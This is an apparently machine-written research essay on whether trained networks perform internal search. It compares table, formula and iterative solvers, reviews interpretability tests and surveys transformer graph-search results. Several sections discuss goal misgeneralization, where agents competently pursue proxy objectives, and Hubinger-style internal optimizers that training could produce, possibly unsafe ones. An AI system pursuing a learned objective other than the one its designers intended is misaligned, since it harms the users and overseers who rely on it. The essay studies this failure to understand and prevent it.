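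The third place is a program wrapped around the network. AlphaZero's tree search is one example, and coding agents now use similar programs to explore alternative repairs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes the program as keeping the candidates, running checks on them and choosing which branch gets more computation. Engineers can read the scoring rule in the code and replace it. This kind of search is not evidence that the network also searches internally, because the program can use a network that only proposes moves without looking ahead.

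### The same answers from different calculations

In the comments under Millidge's 2022 post on direct and amortized optimization, readers disagreed about whether goal-directed behaviour implies internal search. One argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that something close to search probably happens within a forward pass. Another replied that, given the scale of training, the models could have learned heuristics that add up to goal-directed behaviour. The second reader also mentioned reinforcement-learning agents that have no planning component. These agents appear to pursue a goal because training selects their policies for high reward, but at run time they only evaluate the learned policy.

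A small example supports the reply. Suppose that training contains only the ten problems x = 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, and that answers must be positive whole numbers. Three programs can solve all of them:

- A table stores the ten answers and, for any other x, returns the answer to the nearest stored problem.
- A searcher computes (y² − x)² for every y from 1 to 20 and returns the y with the lowest score.
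- A formula takes the square root and rounds it.

All three are 100% accurate in training, but only one of them searches. Testing them on more examples from the same ten problems would not distinguish them. Behaviour can still provide some evidence. A table cannot store every chess position, so strong play in positions that never came up in training rules out a pure lookup table, though not good heuristics.

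Trained networks that behave the same can also differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carries the running answer contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

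They also built a four-unit network with feedback loops and a one-way chain whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at the moment the experimenter reads them. No number of these input–output trials can distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The two systems differ in feedback rather than search, but they show that different mechanisms can match on every possible input, not just the training inputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar match between networks that draw a picture of a skull pixel by pixel. An "imposter" network outputs the right colour at every location, but changing its weights shows that it handles the two halves of the symmetrical skull through separate, tangled pathways.

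### Looking for candidates and their scores

If a network searches, its activations should contain several candidates and some measure of how good each one is. Researchers look for these with probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. A probe should find twenty scores in the square-root searcher and none in the formula, which doesn't score candidates.

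A successful probe can mislead because it may detect something that only correlates with its target. *Searching for Search* notes that a probe for king safety in a chess network might be detecting the number of pieces on the board. A failed probe is even harder to interpret, since the network could store its candidates as threats, or in a format the probe cannot read. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore have low confidence in their conclusion that the Sokoban network does not search. They found no values for its plans, but say it might search with a different heuristic.

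Intervention is a stronger test, because the experimenter changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. For x = 144, the searcher returns 12. If the experimenter makes the score of 12 very bad, the searcher should return 11, whose score of 529 is better than 13's score of 625. Seeing the output change to the second-best candidate is much more informative than just seeing it change, since damaging almost any part of a network changes its output.

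Real networks are harder to edit than this. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the direction in which the Sokoban network planned to push a box from one square. Weak edits sometimes had no effect, and strong ones could make the network act randomly. They suspect some edits failed because the rest of the network still held information that contradicted them.

Even clean interventions can support more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to check every possibility. They tested two algorithms for XOR by changing each algorithm's internal variables and making the matching changes in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network.

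Later work on larger models found related problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that several circuits, meaning subsets of a network's parts, can account for the same behaviour in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and that these circuits computed the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuit evidence changes with reasonable choices by the analyst, and that the circuits in this study were not interchangeable.

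He and colleagues are more optimistic, because they ask when a finite experiment can settle a particular claim. Let D* be the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest mechanism for which the claim is false, when the experimenter divides the trials in the best way. To establish the claim with an error probability of at most α, an experiment needs on average at least

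log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01 nats, that is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number is enough. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they established 220 of 223 claims about circuits.

This is compatible with Méloux and colleagues' result. A claim that some set of at most three components carries an answer can be true of several sets at once. The claim that a network searches is harder to test, because the experimenter first has to say which mechanisms would make it false, and the disagreements over gradient steps show that people answer this differently. Finding an algorithm in a network also doesn't show that it decides the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a chess network in which learned priors override the look-ahead.

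### Changing the computation or the problem

Another approach is to vary how much computation the solver gets. If the searcher can check only the numbers from 1 to 5, it answers 5 for x = 100, while the table and the formula are unaffected. Chen and colleagues ran one language model, GPT-OSS-120B, at medium and high reasoning effort. It wrote larger search trees and won more games at high effort. They take this as causal evidence that more search improves play, though longer reasoning could also help in other ways, such as catching mistakes about where the pieces are.

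A solver that refines a single candidate, as gradient descent does for square roots, would also improve with extra computation. If a network searches, extra computation should help more on problems that require more search. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by counting how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in each Sokoban level. The count did not correlate with the network's use of extra thinking time. This is evidence against a search that resembles A*, but different levels might be hard for another search algorithm. An ordinary feed-forward network does a fixed amount of computation, and removing layers to vary that amount may also remove parts unrelated to search.

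An experimenter can distinguish solvers that agree in training by testing them on unfamiliar problems for which the hypotheses predict different answers. For x = 144, the table returns 10, while the searcher and the formula both return 12. An answer of 12 therefore rules out the table but doesn't distinguish the searcher from the formula. For x = 500, the searcher returns 20, the largest number it can check, and the formula returns 22. The true root is about 22.4, so the searcher's answer is worse. A formula with a built-in cap of 20 would also return 20.

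## How each kind of solver should fail on unfamiliar problems

We can work out how different kinds of solver should fail on unfamiliar problems from a small example. It also helps to understand why good results in training are such weak evidence of good results on other problems.

### Why a low training error is no guarantee

Let G(x) be the gap on problem x, meaning how much worse the solver's answer scores than the best one. Successful training makes G small on average over the training distribution p(x). If later problems come from a different distribution r(x), the new average is

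E_r[G(x)] = E_p[(r(x)/p(x)) × G(x)]

This comes from multiplying and dividing by p(x) inside the average, and it holds if p(x) is above zero wherever r(x) is. The ratio r/p measures how much more common a problem has become. If no problem has become more than ten times as common, the average gap can grow at most tenfold. But the ratio has no upper limit where p(x) is close to zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 50 on a rare type of problem that makes up one in 10,000 training problems, and zero on all others. The average gap in training is then 0.005. If half of the later problems are of the rare type, that type is 5,000 times as common as it was in training, and the average gap is 25.

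If the rare type never came up in training, p(x) is zero and the formula no longer applies. The training average then contains no information about those problems, and a solver's behavior on them depends on how it works.

### Three solvers for one family of problems

Consider the objective

f(y; a) = ½ay² − y

where a is a positive number that specifies the problem. The slope of f at y is ay − 1, so the solution is 1/a, and the gap of any other answer is ½a(y − 1/a)². Training draws a evenly from the range 1 to 2, where the right answers lie between 0.5 and 1.

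Solver A is the straight line 1.408 − 0.477a, fitted to 1/a over the training range by least squares. It represents an amortized network that has learned a trend in the solutions. Its error within the training range is never more than 0.07.

Solver B starts at 0 and takes five gradient steps of size 2/3:

new y = y − (2/3) × (ay − 1)

This step size suits the training range, where five steps bring the answer to within 0.5% of the solution. Solver B uses the slope of f but never computes f itself.

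Solver C takes the same steps, but before accepting a new candidate, it computes f there. If f has not fallen, the solver halves the step and tries again.

| Problem | Right answer | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (in training range) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| a = 4 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 3.47 | 0.251 |
| a = 0.1 | 10 | 1.36 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| a = 0.1, fifty steps | 10 | 1.36 | 9.68 | 9.68 |

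At a = 4, Solver A follows its line below zero and gets the sign wrong. Solver B does even worse because each of its steps multiplies the distance from the solution by 1 − 2a/3, which lies between −1/3 and 1/3 in the training range but is −5/3 at a = 4. Its candidates overshoot by more each time: 0.67, −0.44, 1.41, −1.68 and 3.47. Solver C rejects every full step and takes half steps instead. The gap is about 1.1 for Solver A, 20.7 for Solver B and 0.000002 for Solver C.

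An iterative solver can thus fail worse than a fitted formula. Checking the objective is what helps at a = 4. Networks could fail in the same way, because training could produce layers that compute something like Solver B's steps without anything like Solver C's check.

At a = 0.1 the check makes no difference. Every step goes in the right direction, but the slope is so gentle that five steps cover less than a third of the distance. More steps would fix this, but at a = 4, fifty steps would take Solver B to about −31 billion.

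An experiment in *Model of Models* (Howell, 2026) shows a similar pattern. It compared two ways of fitting a sine wave to ten points. In one, a network reads the points and outputs a small model of the wave in a single pass. The other, MAML, starts from a learned model and adapts it to the points by gradient steps of a fixed size. The training waves had amplitudes up to 5 and all had the same frequency.

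For amplitudes between 6 and 7, the one-pass network's mean squared error rose from 0.0003 to 0.023. MAML's error was 1.86 after five steps, and after twenty steps the numbers overflowed because larger errors produced larger updates. When Howell instead raised the frequency to between 1.5 and 2 times the training value, the one-pass network's error was 8.2 and MAML's was 3.7. Always predicting zero would have given an error of about 4, so neither method was usable, and nothing in the one-pass network's output showed that it was unreliable. Which kind of solver fails worse can therefore depend on how the problems change, even within one family.

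### Competent pursuit of the wrong objective

Solver C's check protects it only if the check uses the right objective. Suppose the user's problems have the form ½ay² + by. In every training problem b was −1, so the programmer wrote −y into Solver C. If b changes to 1 and the programmer doesn't update Solver C, it still minimizes ½ay² − y, even though the right answer is now −1/a.

At a = 4, it returns 0.251 instead of −0.25. This scores 0.38 on the user's objective, where lower is better. The best possible score is −0.125, and returning 0 without calculating anything would score 0. Solver A's answer of −0.50, which is a bad answer to the old problem, also scores about 0, so the more competent solver does worse here. Extra computation also makes the answer worse. At a = 0.1, Solver C's score on the user's objective rises from 3.3 with five steps to 14.4 with fifty.

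Goal misgeneralization is this kind of failure in a trained system. In new conditions, the system competently pursues an objective that matched the intended one only in training. A programmer wrote Solver C's objective, whereas the trained system learns the wrong objective even though the feedback it received in training was correct.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure, in which the system can no longer do anything useful. They tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, accompanied by a bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they swapped the bot for one that always used a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and collected more and more negative reward. The agent kept following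 even though it could observe this reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Their definition of goal misgeneralization concerns behaviour, so a solver can meet it without having an internal objective. For example, when b = 1 and a = 1.5, the right answer is −0.67, but Solver A returns 0.69 and Solver C returns 0.67. Both answers seem to fit the old objective, but only Solver C computes that objective.

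Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

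*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studied how common such revealing levels need to be. In one environment, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal that works almost as well in training. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals.

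They proved that a policy of pursuing the proxy goal can survive training if these mazes are rare enough. Suppose they make up 1% of training, scores run from 0 to 1, and going to the corner lowers the score by 0.8 in each of them. The average loss in training is then 0.008, so if training stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best score, it can settle on this one. If the cheese is always away from the corner after training, the average loss is 0.8, as the reweighting formula gives with a ratio of 100. The proof doesn't establish how likely training is to find such a policy.

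Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training, the mouse headed for the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in an environment with keys and chests, where the proxy goal is to collect keys, and about 1% in one where the cheese usually sits on a dish. Below these thresholds, the agents still scored highly on the proxy goal, so they could still navigate.

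Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods in which an adversary selects levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. Regret is the gap G in this setting. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary presents more of those mazes, which in effect raises p(x) where the gap is large. In the corner mazes, every version of this method worked when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which received the exact best score for each level, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

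Without exact scores, the adversary has to estimate regret. In the environment with keys and chests, the estimates were so biased that training with the same adversary did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that designers can produce the distinguishing levels before deployment and reward the agent correctly in them.

### Millidge's safety argument

If solvers fail in different ways, some may be safer than others. Millidge's 2022 argument that amortized systems are likely to be safer than direct optimizers has four premises:

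1. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer's behaviour can diverge arbitrarily far from its past behaviour.
2. An amortized system's abilities in new situations depend on how well its network generalizes, and current networks do not generalize accurately very far from their training data.
3. Training fits the distribution of solutions in the data. If unsafe solutions are very improbable there, better training makes the system safer, and the main remaining risk is misgeneralization.
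4. Networks improve along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as they get more data and computing power. Engineers could therefore characterize an amortized system's behaviour outside its training distribution before deploying it.

Millidge concludes that amortized systems will probably stay near their past behaviour, fail predictably and be less prone to sudden jumps in ability. Safety depends on designing the objective well for a direct optimizer, and also on designing the dataset well for an amortized system. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine both kinds of optimization.

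#### Staying near past behaviour

Solver C illustrates the claim about direct optimizers. In training its answers lie between 0.5 and 1, but with fifty steps at a = 0.1 it returns 9.68. Going outside that range is a success here, since the right answer is 10, and anyone who knows the objective could easily predict it. Direct optimizers become hard to predict when nobody can work out the best solution in advance, and dangerous when the best solution by the written objective is one the designers would have rejected.

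Poor generalization is not enough to establish the claim about amortized systems, because an inaccurate answer need not be close to past answers. For example, Solver A generalizes poorly and returns a negative number at a = 4, even though every correct answer in training was positive.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) provide better support in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The outputs often drifted toward a constant close to the best prediction that ignores the input. In the toy family, that prediction is 0.69, the average of 1/a in training. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals in the networks' later layers, so the output depended mostly on terms that are the same for every input.

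Engineers can use this drift to make a network cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each choice, which was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining is the best choice when the input is unknown, so the networks abstain more as they drift toward the constant. But the researchers also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network.

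Repeating past behaviour is not always safe either. The agent in the coin game failed by running to the end of the level, as it always had.

#### Failing predictably

A failure can be predictable even when the agent acts competently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained some of the agents on a different object. Each test maze contained two objects drawn from 24 kinds, which gave 276 possible pairs.

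The agents' choices between objects were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct about 90% of the time.

The preferences also depended on training history in regular ways. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. Brown and Young built a simple model of how these values change during training. After they fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried did.

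This supports Millidge's claim that engineers can predict behaviour outside the training distribution. But Brown and Young fitted their model to the choices of similar agents in unfamiliar mazes, so they did not derive the predictions from training performance alone. They also used only one type of network in one kind of maze. Predicting that an agent will pursue the wrong object does not make the agent safe, although it gives engineers a chance to change the training.

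#### What scaling laws predict

A reader of Millidge's post doubted that scaling laws measured on familiar data can forecast errors on unfamiliar data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) support this objection in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They tested models that predict a material's formation energy, which scientists otherwise obtain from slow quantum-mechanical calculations. In one test, they trained a network only on materials without hydrogen. As they increased the training set from 10,000 to a million materials, the error on new materials without hydrogen kept falling, but the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, with the network increasingly overestimating their energies.

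Most of the more than 700 tests in that study were much easier. When Li and colleagues trained a network only on materials with up to four elements, its error on materials with five or more fell steadily as the training set grew. Based on the features the models used, almost all of these materials lay in regions that the training data covered well, while most of the hydrogen compounds lay outside those regions. Leaving a category out of training therefore does not guarantee that its members are unlike the training data.

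More recently, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, trained networks to predict the energies of atomic structures and the forces in them, using between 10,000 and 1.16 million structures. They fitted the curve

error = floor + (N/N₀)^(−k)

where N is the number of training structures, k sets how fast the error falls, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Both k and the floor changed with the test set. So did the ranking of methods for choosing training data. Selecting structures evenly across chemical formulas was slightly worse than random selection on familiar data but markedly better on a shifted test set. How well the training data covered the chemistry of the test set was a good guide to which methods would do better than random selection.

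There is evidence on the other side. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the losses of language models on different datasets follow consistent laws across many architectures and training conditions, and that the training data largely determine these laws. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) uses a law of this kind for models that read heart recordings:

excess loss on new data ≈ K × (excess loss on familiar data)^κ

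The excess loss is the part of the loss above the floor, and K and κ are positive constants. These constants differ for each new dataset, so fitting them requires data from the new distribution. A law of this form also implies that the two losses fall together, which did not happen with the hydrogen compounds. Scaling laws can help forecast performance on a distribution that engineers have already sampled, but they are much less useful for one that nobody anticipated.

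#### Unsafe data and internal optimizers

The premise about data has a similar weakness. Unsafe solutions can be improbable on average in training and still be the usual response to some rare input. If that input becomes common, the unsafe solutions will too. Another reader pointed out that if a system produces its own training data, enough exploration could lead that data to include the unsafe solutions that a direct optimizer would find, and removing them might be as hard as constraining the direct optimizer.

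Training might also produce an internal optimizer, and Millidge's conclusion about amortized systems might not apply to it. It could fail like Solver B, by taking steps that no longer suit the problem, or like Solver C with the old sign, by competently minimizing the wrong objective. Millidge raised the possibility of internal optimizers in a postscript, but thought that a fixed number of layers and the lack of loops would make powerful ones hard to form. One commenter objected that this was too confident, because nobody knows what architecture direct optimization requires.

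### Predictions for real networks

The toy solvers suggest what to look for in trained networks. To check for some of the signs below, the experimenter must vary the number of steps, which only some architectures allow.

| Solver | Expected failure | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Table of stored answers | Returns the answer to a similar training problem | Outputs never leave the set of training answers |
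| Fitted formula | Continues a learned trend or drifts toward an average answer | Error grows with distance from the training data, even on problems that are easy to solve directly |
| Repeated steps without a check | Diverges or stops too early | Extra steps improve some answers and ruin others |
| Repeated steps, checked against the right objective | Stops too early or gets stuck in a local minimum | Extra steps never make the score worse |
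| Repeated steps, checked against the wrong objective | Competently pursues the old objective | Extra steps improve the old score but can worsen the intended one |

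## Why training might produce internal search, and what network depth allows

How a solver fails on unfamiliar problems depends on what it computes, so it matters which kind of solver training tends to produce. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave three reasons why training might favour an internal optimizer: search adapts to new problems, a search program can be much shorter than a table of answers, and both qualities are more useful when tasks vary. They also described pressures against search. Their arguments were theoretical because they expected internal optimizers mainly in more advanced systems. Researchers have since trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on path-finding problems simple enough that they can tell when search appears.

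### Varied tasks and short programs

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why variety might matter. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The problems come in N kinds, and each kind needs a completely different policy. Training can tune the network for each kind separately, which divides the effort by N. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure, which then contributes x bits to whatever problem comes up. Each problem gets a total of

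(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x²:

| Kinds of problem | Bits per problem from tuning alone | Best x | Bits per problem with the best x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 10 | 505 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Search adds almost nothing with 2 kinds of problem, but with 200 it doubles the total, and training devotes all its resources to search. This result assumes that tuning for one kind of problem never helps with another. Real problems share structure, so the effective N can be much smaller than the number of problems. Experiments on in-context regression test the effect of variety more directly, because researchers choose exactly how many tasks to train on.

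The argument about program length is easiest to see by counting. In a directed graph with ten labelled nodes, each node can have an arrow to any of the nine others. That makes 90 possible arrows, each present or absent, and 2^90 graphs, or about 1.2 × 10^27. A table that gives the right first step from node 1 to node 10 needs an entry for every graph. The following program does the same job:

1. Mark the goal.
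2. If the start has an arrow to a marked node, go to that node.
3. Otherwise, mark all the nodes with an arrow to a node that is already marked, and return to step 2. If there are none left to mark, no path exists.

Adding an eleventh node makes the table about a million times larger but does not change the program. A billion training examples would fill less than a billionth of a billionth of the ten-node table, so a network that does well on new graphs must have learned something more general than individual table entries.

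Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search could have an advantage even if training contains only one maze. A list of turns for a route through 100 two-way junctions takes 100 bits, which is shorter than any realistic path-finding program. For a route through 100,000 junctions, the list takes 100,000 bits and the program is shorter. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might find a program that solves every maze. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear whether gradient descent has such a strong preference.

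### Heuristics that cover the common cases

A table is the weakest alternative to search. A stronger one is a rule that goes straight to the goal if an arrow leads there, and otherwise goes to any neighbor with an arrow to the goal. If all 2^90 graphs are equally likely, the start has no arrow to the goal half the time. The chance that none of the eight other nodes provides a two-step route is (3/4)^8, or about 0.10. The rule therefore finds a correct step in about 95% of graphs without searching beyond two steps.

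Written as code, this rule isn't much shorter than the full program. The difference is larger in a network, because the program repeats one instruction until it finishes, while a standard transformer has separate parameters in each layer. Training has to learn the instruction again for every layer that uses it, so even a program of a few lines needs many parameters.

The two-step rule may also be easier for gradient descent to find. Checking for a direct arrow gives the right step in half the graphs, and the two-step check improves on that. A complicated search procedure might not help until most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce the loss, so it can miss a good algorithm if all the similar ones perform badly. In path-finding, however, the two-step rule is also the beginning of the full program, so learning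 the common cases could lead a network toward search if the training data include enough harder ones.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, by Ivan Vendrov, disputes the argument from program length. Vendrov later agreed that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics was a strong argument for expecting something like the search algorithm A*, but still considered the argument from program length wrong for current machine learning. One method for producing heuristics, relaxation, drops some of a problem's constraints and uses the easier problem as a guide. For example, a path-finder can ignore the walls of a maze and prefer squares that are close to the exit in a straight line.

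Another version of that argument says that simple behaviours correspond to a larger share of the possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to produce one. A contributor to the discussion *we will select for “explicit search processes with simple objectives”* pointed out that this needs further assumptions about the model. If the model is a single N-by-N matrix, its behaviour generally has no description shorter than the matrix. Matrices that lose information have simpler behaviour, but a random matrix almost never loses information, so the pressure toward short descriptions is negligible.

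A penalty on run time should discourage search, because it favors heuristics computed in advance, during training. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) for a problem can never be an internal optimizer. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gives a reason not to rely on such penalties for safety. Some tasks might require even a minimal circuit to search for a model of its own, and the fastest search algorithm need not find the fastest model. It could find an unsafe model even if the fastest one would have been safe. Ordinary transformers have a fixed number of layers, which limits their run time rather than penalizing it.

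### What a fixed number of layers can compute

This limit is one reason Millidge doubted that powerful internal optimizers would form. Another is that tree search needs branching computations, which a forward pass does not support. Millidge added that larger networks or new architectures could change this. The commenter who found Millidge too confident objected that the argument bases its idea of optimization on graph search, whereas feed-forward networks can compute a very wide range of functions. *Searching for Searching for Search* takes an intermediate position, arguing that a network would have to approximate a search of unlimited length because the full search cannot fit into a forward pass. Recurrent networks, such as the one that plays Sokoban, can reuse their layers and store intermediate results.

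Even if optimization does mean graph search, a network with only a few layers can do a surprising amount. Ma and Sojoudi show this in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, published in November 2026 with computer-checked proofs. The network's input lists the arrows of a graph, with one token for each arrow's source and another for its target, followed by the goal and the start. The network then writes out a depth-first search one node at a time, following arrows to unvisited nodes and backing up at dead ends.

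One layer can do this only very inefficiently. In a transformer layer, attention heads let each position gather information from other positions. With only one layer, the position that outputs the next node can gather the targets of the arrows, but the target tokens do not yet include information about their sources, so the layer must deliver information about all the arrows at once. Ma and Sojoudi prove that the product of the number of heads, the network's width and its numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to N² on dense graphs with N nodes.

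With two layers, growth in proportion to N log N is enough. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 instead of a million. The first layer copies each arrow's source to the position of its target, so the second can look up just the arrows that leave the current node. One head in the second layer gives a high score to the nodes those arrows lead to and cancels the score of any the search has already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the node to back up to, so the network moves to an unvisited node if it can and otherwise backs up.

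Extra layers let the network look ahead before each move. For k layers, where k is at least 3, the horizon in Ma and Sojoudi's construction is

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, which is 3 steps for four layers, 9 for six and 33 for eight. The first two layers record what each node can reach in one step. Each layer after that, except the last, combines these records and doubles their range. If node A can reach B in four steps and B can reach C in four, the next layer can record that A reaches C in eight. The last layer picks an unvisited neighbour from which the goal is within range, if there is one. It does not necessarily pick the neighbour closest to the goal, so a longer horizon does not by itself guarantee a short path.

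The construction needs no branching program because its layers follow all the branches in parallel. This weakens Millidge's argument, but only for problems like this one, where the input lists every node and the network's width grows with the number of nodes. A chess position has around 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 sequences of four moves, and a chess network has to compute the resulting positions. A network of realistic width cannot follow all of these sequences, so it would have to select which ones to compute.

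*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct networks that search selectively in this way. An outside program reveals new states and provides an estimated value for each visited state, and the network chooses which state to explore next. Three layers are enough to always choose the unvisited state whose parent has the best estimate, and twelve are enough for a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. These theoretical networks use a simplified form of attention and allow arbitrary calculations at each position, so a real transformer might need more layers.

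### From possible to learned

These constructions show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Ma and Sojoudi also prove a result about learning, but only for the two-layer network. They fix the first layer and parts of the second, and start the remaining parameters at values slightly biased toward the correct solution. Training uses a single graph structure with its nodes relabelled in every possible way. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the network learns to make valid moves on every directed graph with the same number of nodes.

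During training, the written-out search traces in this result supply the correct next move at every step of the search, including when to back up, so the network doesn't have to learn depth-first search from final answers alone. When the trained network runs, it uses the trace as its memory of which nodes it has visited. The search is therefore spread over many forward passes and is readable in the trace. This learning result does not cover the look-ahead of up to 33 steps inside a single pass.

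Networks can sometimes learn to search without demonstrations. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified transformer that explores a hidden tree and earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that training on trees of depth 1 and then depth 2 produces a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees. On depth-1 trees, the network learns to back up from a wrong leaf and not to repeat a move. It then learns on depth-2 trees to leave a branch once it has tried everything there. The task's rules help, because an episode ends without reward as soon as the network repeats a move. This search also takes many passes through the network, with the history of moves as its memory.

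Experiments with ordinary training give more mixed results. Kim and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on traces of several search algorithms. The networks performed about as well as the algorithms they imitated. But when the algorithm was more complicated, the network's probabilities for the next move were quite different from the algorithm's, so it probably had not learned the same procedure. The networks handled problems somewhat harder than those in training but did worse on much harder ones. In a separate test on finding academic papers, training on search traces raised the success rate of the language model Qwen3-8B from 26% to 50%.

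### Learning to search within one pass

The experiments most relevant to internal search require the network to answer immediately. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave six-layer transformers a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and asked for the next node on a path. They trained each network on 883 million examples, using random graphs for some networks and a "balanced" set for others. Random graphs usually require only one or two steps of look-ahead. They built the balanced set so that heuristics would not help and every amount of look-ahead up to 20 steps was equally common.

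The networks trained on random graphs did badly on problems that needed more look-ahead, even at five steps, which did occur in their training data. The networks trained on the balanced set were almost perfect on every test. Both groups had the same architecture and number of examples, so the difference came from the training data. This supports the view that gradient descent produces heuristics when they cover the common cases, and shows that it can produce a general algorithm when they don't.

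Saparov and colleagues identified the algorithm by changing individual attention weights and input features and measuring the effects on the network's calculations. In the networks trained on the balanced set, each node's position stored a set of reachable nodes, and successive layers merged these sets. This resembles Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead layers, except that training produced it. The researchers did not find the algorithm when they applied the same analysis to an untrained network. The merging was less efficient than it could have been, which may explain why a network trained on up to 12 steps of look-ahead could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more.

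This comes close to the definition of search, since the network works out which neighbours lead to the goal and selects one. But the criterion for selecting comes from the input, which specifies the goal, so the experiment is evidence that training can produce internal search, but not that it produces an internal objective different from the intended one.

Eight-layer networks were trained from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not learn it more reliably at the sizes tested. Letting the networks write out a depth-first search made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult. These networks had to learn every layer from scratch, unlike in Ma and Sojoudi's proof.

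*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains one way depth and data interact. Its networks had to predict which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. The paper proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this task exactly when connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers. A competing heuristic is to predict that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours.

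Standard two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, they almost never got every pair right, although no two connected nodes in a chain are more than 9 steps apart. The analysis of the simplified network suggests that when many training graphs contain paths beyond the network's limit, the exact algorithm fails on them and gradient descent strengthens the heuristic instead. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs from training, the standard transformers also succeeded on the chains. When the training graphs were too easy, the simplified networks failed on longer paths. Training worked best on problems that went up to the network's limit but not beyond it.

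A network can sometimes predict whether two nodes are connected without searching. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grid graphs but poor generalization on separate chains. A likely reason is that a network can learn coordinates for the nodes of a grid and compare them without tracing a path.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested what happens when training includes no easier problems to build on. They used star graphs, which have several branches of equal length leading out from a central node. The network is given the end of one branch and must output that branch's first node. Each training run used branches of only one length, so the network could do better than guessing only by learning the whole calculation.

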